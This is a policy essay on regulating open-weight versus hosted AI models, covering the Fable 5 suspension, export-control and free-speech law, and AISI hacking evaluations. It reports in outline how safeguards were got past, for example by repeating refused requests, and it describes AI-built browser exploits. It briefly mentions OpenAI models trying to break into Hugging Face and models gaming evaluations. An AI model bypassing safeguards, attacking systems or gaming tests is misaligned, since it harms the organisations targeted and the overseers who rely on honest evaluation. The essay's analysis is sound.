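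Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the demonstration had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

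Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail. Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic chose the tests and wanted to redeploy its product, but it named the models, whereas the government published no evidence for Sacks's description. The results suggest that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but they can't rule out the broader worry that someone would soon find a more powerful one.

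The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to the public the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government.

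Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks both a trusted process for evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

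### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The weights count as technology under the export rules more clearly than any other part of a hosted model, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that they might include people needed to fix the fault.

To justify cutting off customers, Commerce needs a broader theory. It could argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an article in Just Security gives the example of someone abroad getting an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. Because the answer reaches the user, the provider has almost certainly released it. But this theory is hard to apply to the June letter, which covered two entire models and did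 not identify any dangerous answers or the controlled items they related to.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to argue that access to the model amounts to a release of it, because users can copy its abilities by distillation. The essay finds this a considerable stretch, because a customer sees only the model's answers. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

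The essay also compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled person can sometimes do. The deemed-export rule nevertheless excludes object code. Distillation may now be more practical than this comparison implies, since Anthropic says Chinese companies collected millions of exchanges. But it produces a different model with some of the same abilities, so it is still hard to say that the provider released its own weights.

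A recent bill also weakens Commerce's position. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. The regulation that Commerce cited in its letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, whereas the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries.

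The Treasury can restrict some cloud services under its sanctions powers, and has done so for Russia. But those powers come from a different statute, which exempts "informational materials", and Commerce probably cannot use them, according to the Harvard Law Review.

The law gives weak support to a ban on all foreign use of a model and somewhat better support to a control on particular kinds of answer. Legion LegalTech, an American company that lost access because it employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so Legion no longer needed a ruling to regain access.

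### Why the same order would fail against a download

Whatever its legal merits, the order was effective. With one letter to one company, it cut off everyone's access to two models, including that of paying customers and the defenders using Mythos 5. A similar letter to Moonshot's American users about Kimi K2.7 would have had no comparable effect, because its weights were already on other people's machines. Throughout the suspension, anyone could have used Kimi K2.7 to get the exploit code from the Amazon report.

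*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal shows such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable abilities remain available elsewhere. This may partly explain the reversal, but the government also obtained a new filter and several commitments before it relented.

The order affected the form of release that already had filters, logs and a company able to close accounts. If governments use this power often, customers may decide that depending on a hosted model is risky and move to open weights, where governments have less control.

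### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act applies to a general-purpose model whether the provider offers it as a download or through an API. Since August 2025, the provider of a new model has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

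Article 53 exempts open-source models from the first two duties, on the reasoning that an open release already gives other developers much of the information the documents would contain. To qualify, a provider must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Downloadable weights alone aren't enough, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude models with research-only or non-commercial licences. The copyright and training-data duties still apply to open-source models because weights reveal little about either subject.

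The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, though a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. A common estimate of the computing involved is:

*Training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens*

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, well over the threshold. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. Providers of the largest open-weight models therefore have the same duties as providers of closed ones. They must test their models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, although protection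 against theft does little once the provider has published the weights.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can comply fully if it hosts the only copy. If it has published the weights, it can take down its own page and ask hosting sites to do the same, but other copies may stay available, as they did with WizardLM-2. Özcan and colleagues argue that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of models that nobody can recall. For open weights, the Act's testing duties are more useful than the power to request a recall, because a provider can carry them out before publication.

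These rules also don't cover some dual-use research, such as a paper or dataset released without a model, and the Act exempts models built solely for scientific research. A specialised biological model such as Evo 2 probably doesn't count as general-purpose, so its developers could publish it without the tests required for a large chatbot.

### China's policy of openness and control

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the effect of US and EU rules depends partly on what the Chinese government allows. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as approval of open weights whatever the risk, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next theme was security and controllability. China's main regulation on generative AI also requires equal emphasis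 on development and security.

Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so its inaction implies that it did not consider the risk of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases also benefit China by spreading its technology abroad and attracting investors and staff to start-ups. They let a company short of chips reach users who run the model on their own hardware, while it saves its own chips for training.

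Political dissent seems an unlikely reason for a crackdown. Webster argues that someone could run an uncensored model privately but would have to reach other people through platforms that check identities and monitor users. China also closely regulates AI services hosted for its public, especially for political content. As in the United States, the government has more control over hosted services than over model files.

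In August, Webster considered hacking a more plausible trigger, if open models began to threaten Chinese interests. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox followed in October, and attackers could use the same method against Chinese organisations. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, so at least one Chinese developer saw a reason for restraint, but it still published the weights.

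### Code, weights and the First Amendment

An American law that stopped developers from publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which require permission before someone speaks. Whether these protections apply depends partly on what the developer wants to publish.

Papers have the strongest First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas to people, but source code also has substantial protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts also consider what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked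 DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly instruct machines. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

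An essay in Lawfare makes the opposing argument, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling reason for a restriction and tailor it narrowly. This argument fits a chatbot better than a model that predicts protein structures. Its proponents must also explain whose speech the weights are. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* notes that a chatbot can express opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

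The Supreme Court has not settled whether model weights are speech, and a law's design may matter as much as the answer. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, and that restricting open releases or API access would be an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer on whether weights are speech.

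*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what those protections might be. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and get prompt review by a court. The June letter to Anthropic included no similar protections. A licensing system for weights could include them, but a short deadline would be hard to reconcile with months of safety testing.

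### Proposals to restrict open weights

In the second half of 2026 the American debate turned to Chinese models. Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to an August article in Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and another suggestion was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to a September article in Lawfare.

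Export controls are poorly suited to restricting foreign models because those models are coming into the United States. The government has separate powers over foreign technology that threatens American communications and information systems. Harvard Law Review found those powers poorly suited to Fable 5 because they were designed for imports, which would make them more suitable for Kimi K3. Sanctions could stop Americans from paying or dealing with a Chinese developer, but they would be less effective against free downloads, and users could argue that weights are exempt as informational materials.

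Host liability would have more practical effect on large models such as Kimi K3, because a rule for American cloud companies would stop much of the ordinary use of these models in the United States. The rule would not affect hosts in other countries, and it would need a reliable way to recognise renamed or fine-tuned copies.

For American developers, the government could require a licence before publication. A restriction at that stage can still prevent weights from being copied, but it also faces the strongest free-speech objection. Published material is generally exempt from export controls, so Commerce would probably have to exclude weights from that exemption, as it does encryption software and gun files. Another article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check each recipient's identity, which would end open access. Such controls would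 also do little about misuse inside the United States, since export rules are aimed at foreigners.

A restriction on American releases might increase the use of foreign ones. Many universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to train a leading model, and an article in Just Security argues that they would build on Chinese models instead. The safety gained would then depend on how far the best American open models were ahead of the Chinese ones, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were already Chinese. An agreement with China would avoid this problem, but the Chinese government has not yet decided on limits of its own.

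In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Chips are the obvious candidate, because a government can withhold them before anyone trains a model. But chip controls slow the training of both harmless and dangerous models, and they don't affect weights that already exist.

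The Tech Policy Press article calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but would require their developers, like those of closed models, to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Such a duty could require tampering tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, without banning publication in advance. American regulators could enforce this duty against Meta or OpenAI, but would have much less leverage over a Chinese company that publishes its weights for free and has no business in the United States.

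## Why the debate centres on weights

Most of these proposals concern weights, although papers, code and datasets can also spread dangerous abilities. Weights get the attention because they are as permanent as a published paper and have much of a hosted model's readiness for use. A weight file is an exact, portable copy of the result of an expensive training run, and once the developer publishes it, they can no longer monitor use, correct faults or revoke access.

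Publishing weights also can't be undone, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish them later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. The asymmetry gives an unsure developer a reason to wait, though waiting also delays any good that people would do with the model.

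### The argument from 2023 to 2026

In an influential early paper from September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as staged release and access for vetted researchers.

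That autumn an American executive order asked the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. Kapoor and colleagues defined open models in much the same way, because many of the harms people feared arise when a developer gives up exclusive control over how others use a model. NTIA, part of the department, published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later, so it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

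By 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* had a separate section on open-weight models. It accepts that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that applies to AI policy generally. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The dilemma is worse for open weights than for hosted models, because a late restriction doesn't affect copies people already have.

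### Marginal risk as a procedure

NTIA's caution owed much to the idea of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had looked at research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the studies did not clearly assess what open models added to the risk from closed models and older tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone claiming a danger should work through these steps:

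1. Threat: specify who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. Existing defences: establish what already prevents or limits the harm.
4. Added risk: find evidence of what the open model changes, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ease of defence: consider how readily defenders could deal with the addition.

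They also wanted analysts to state their assumptions and uncertainties. They thought much of the dispute arose because different studies had covered different steps. For example, one person might describe a threat by showing that a model writes convincing scam emails, and another might describe a defence by replying that spam filters would catch them, but neither would have measured the added risk.

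In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited the automated search for software flaws as a case where the added risk was low, judging by experience with earlier technology. The Firefox test of October 2026 is a good reason to repeat that assessment. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes what GLM-5.3 did in that test.

The threat is an attacker with little skill who sets up a web page that reads files from the computer of any Firefox user who loads it. The user doesn't have to click on anything. The attacker can steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. To build the page, the attacker studies a security fix that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, has published but not yet sent to users.

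Attackers could already exploit this interval, known as the patch gap, but few did because it took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a leading closed model. The existing defences were frequent updates and the protections inside the browser. Those protections stopped GLM-5.3 at first. In one attempt it found a way to read and change the browser's memory but still couldn't open the target file, so it added further stages to the attack. On the most recent versions it also needed a separate, unpublished flaw.

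Each of the six successful attacks cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours, while Firefox ships updates weekly. The added risk is smaller than that price suggests, because Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, partly on building a realistic test environment. An attacker would have to pay some of that too, but only once. Without a matching test of an earlier open-weight model, it is also hard to tell how much of the ability was new.

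The experiment used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai, and none of them blocked the work. An attacker would not have needed the weights to do the same. The hosts could start blocking such requests, but because the weights are published, nobody can block them for people who run their own copies.

Defence was fairly easy in this case. Mozilla repaired the unpublished flaw in its release of 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though they might succeed with a stronger model or better instructions. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine them. Small open-source projects have fewer people to make such changes.

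So the release added a real risk, part of which Mozilla could remove within weeks. This doesn't establish the broader claim that open weights help attackers, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. The conclusion may also date quickly, because anyone assessing the next open-weight model would have to count GLM-5.3 as part of the existing risk.

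### The AI Security Institute's study, July 2026

Step four depends heavily on how far open models are behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this gap for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

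One part of the study tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

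The other part used simulated networks, in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model generally got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
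|---|---|---|
| Match on the narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older |
| Match on the simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |
| Cost of a full network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The open models were also much cheaper. A full network run with either Claude Opus model cost about $85, roughly 70 times as much as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, so running the weights privately might cost more or less.

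The models' own safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than tasks. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that stalled might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study covered only hacking, and AISI could not predict whether open models would match the large advance that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

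### Kimi K3 and later estimates

A partial answer came within a week, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used "The Last Ones" and a public test called ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and records how far the model gets towards controlling the target. The agencies switched off the external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

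| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading models. It still completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The agencies ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

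The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking for a model to train on. This explanation is plausible but untested. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much better at hacking.

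Several groups have since estimated the gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines tests of hacking ability into an index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The last figure in the table is the time between the release of Mythos 5 in June and the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

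| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier average | General | The leading ones | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | The leading ones | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
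| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, but small differences between the rows mean little, because each estimate depends on its date and on the test used. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew by 29 days in 29 days because no better open model had come out. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every generation of models with a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. All these estimates also leave out unreleased closed models.

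Open models can become more dangerous even if they remain equally far behind closed ones. AISI thinks their lag in hacking has broadly held since July, but their abilities have improved a great deal. In July, the best open model usually got about halfway through a simulated attack. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was doing about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on harder networks, although Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training.

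### Two conclusions from a short lag

People draw opposite lessons from these numbers. One is that publishing weights seems to add little when closed models have offered the same ability for four months, so a developer that withholds its weights mainly loses users to a rival. AISI draws the other lesson, that defenders with access to the best closed models have only a few months to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without the same safeguards.

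Both can be true because they answer different questions. A developer deciding about one release wants to know what would happen if it alone held back, while a hospital or government wants to know when such abilities will be freely available, whoever publishes them. If the lag before they are freely available is short, one developer's restraint is less effective and everyone's preparations are more urgent.

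The claim that open weights add little also assumes that attackers can use what closed models offer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the tests and competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer. Even so, the joint evaluation scored the closed models with their external safeguards off, a version ordinary customers can't buy.

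The existing risk is therefore greater than older open models alone would create, because attackers also get help from hosted models, as the activist who used Claude against 42 organisations did. But it is smaller than it would be if attackers could use the full ability of the best closed model. A study that uses that full ability as its baseline will understate the risk that open weights add.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast they can make repairs. Fasano and colleagues think the head start that Anthropic gave defenders in April is over, because GLM-5.3, released in August, can also build complete attacks by itself. Barry's estimate casts some doubt on this because, counted back from August, it would put GLM-5.3 at the level of the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Either way, defenders got months, and by late May open-source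 maintainers had fixed only about 2% of the serious flaws that Anthropic's scan had probably found.

### What open weights offer

Open weights have benefits that a hosted model can only partly provide, most clearly in research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some work on how models function requires access to the weights, and that a provider's safety measures can block legitimate experiments. One team, for instance, needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult one another. AISI, which warns about the irreversible risk of open releases, also relies on open weights for some of its safety research.

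Some research requires more than a model's weights. Someone studying how a model picks up bias, for example, has to compare the model with its training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. Even so, a 2023 transparency index found that developers of major open models generally disclosed more than their closed rivals.

The privacy and stable versions that hospitals and other users value in open-weight models can also help with security. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, which used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can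 change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

The Hugging Face case shows that open weights can help a defender with skilled engineers, but it is much weaker evidence that they would help a hospital. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. These may help organisations with smaller security teams, but someone still has to install the fixes.

There is good evidence, including AISI's cost figures, that open models increase competition. Cloutier and colleagues add that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that Fireworks, a single hosting company, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume may have grown since then. Lower prices also help attackers, who can afford more attempts.

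The claim about shared power is harder to test. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, whereas people who have a model's weights can set their own limits or adapt it to a language the developer neglected. They also expect a wider variety of models to make society less vulnerable to a fault in any one product. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that if thousands of applications use the same few open models, a flaw in one model can affect every application that uses it.

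Free weights also don't supply chips, electricity or trained staff. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while more than half do in some countries.

How much people would lose under a restriction depends on which of these benefits they could get another way. Vetted access could provide much of the research benefit, as Seger and her colleagues proposed, and a provider could promise to keep old versions running. Neither would help someone who wants to be fully independent of the provider.

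### Objections to the focus on weights

Solaiman and colleagues think the debate pays too much attention to what developers release and too little to who can use it. They divide access into resources, technical usability and usefulness for a particular purpose. In early 2025, DeepSeek V3 needed at least $256,000 of chips to run as its makers recommended, so most people couldn't afford to run it even though its weights were free. Most users of an open model therefore pay a hosting company, which isn't always cheaper than using a closed model. Llama 3.1 405B cost about $16 per million tokens of output, compared with $15 for the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

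An easy interface may also help an unskilled criminal more than a weight file does. Solaiman and colleagues note that people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code, and that others built simple apps on image generators to make sexual images of people without their consent.

This objection is a good reason not to treat every weight release as equally dangerous, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying about weights, because people who can use them help those who can't. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Only some of them can strip the safeguards from a large model, but any of them can download a version that someone else has stripped. Solaiman and colleagues describe who can use a model today, but that group tends to grow after a release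 as hardware needs and prices fall.

Another objection is that marginal risk, the usual standard for judging weights, understates the combined effect of a series of releases. Suppose, for illustration, that developers publish any model that raises expected harm by no more than 10% over what is already available. Eight releases that each add 10% would all pass the test, but together they would more than double expected harm. Bengio and colleagues make the same general point about small increases. Under the framework, developers should check periodically whether the total increase has changed what they should release. They could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year, as well as with its latest rival.

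Dangerous abilities also spread by routes that a rule about weights would not cover. Agents can rebuild some models from papers, rivals can distil hosted models, and a public dataset can restore a missing ability to a biological model for less than $100. In biology, a laboratory's unpublished measurements may be harder to replace than any model, so a policy aimed only at weights could protect the wrong thing. But for the most capable general-purpose models, weights are still the hardest part for outsiders to replace, because training is so expensive. Distillation reduces that cost, but the distiller still has to train a model, and the result reaches the public only if someone publishes its weights.

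### The case for stricter thresholds before release

Concordia AI and Z.ai accept most of the benefits of open weights but still argue that an open-weight model should face a lower danger threshold than a hosted one. A hosted model with a worrying ability can be safe enough if filters, account checks and bans reduce the risk, but none of these reliably applies to a downloaded model. They therefore argue that the developer should judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it, not by how it behaves on release. Their framework cites evidence that the difference between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size.

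Its threshold combines four considerations. Three determine the risk: the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it and what abilities it gives them. The fourth, society's resilience, determines how much risk is tolerable, and depends on defences such as DNA screening and computer security. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore become acceptable once those defences have improved enough.

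The result places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers may publish green models with ordinary precautions. Yellow models call for a staged or restricted release, and developers should not release red models until they have reassessed them. If a published model later turns out to be red, only hosts, platforms and users can respond.

The framework also scales testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures. This saves effort, but the damage a model can do to a company's network doesn't depend on how much better the leading models are. Kimi K3 was far below them in July and could still take over a simulated company network once in ten tries.

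Strict thresholds also need tests that can detect when a model crosses them. Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests. This is a reason for a wider safety margin, but it also makes any particular margin hard to defend.

The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because Z.ai had vetted security partners examine the model first, then offered API access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Fasano and colleagues nevertheless consider the released model's safeguards too weak to limit misuse meaningfully, and the Firefox attacks came within three months of the model's August launch. The framework recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration, so outsiders can't easily tell what result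 would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights.
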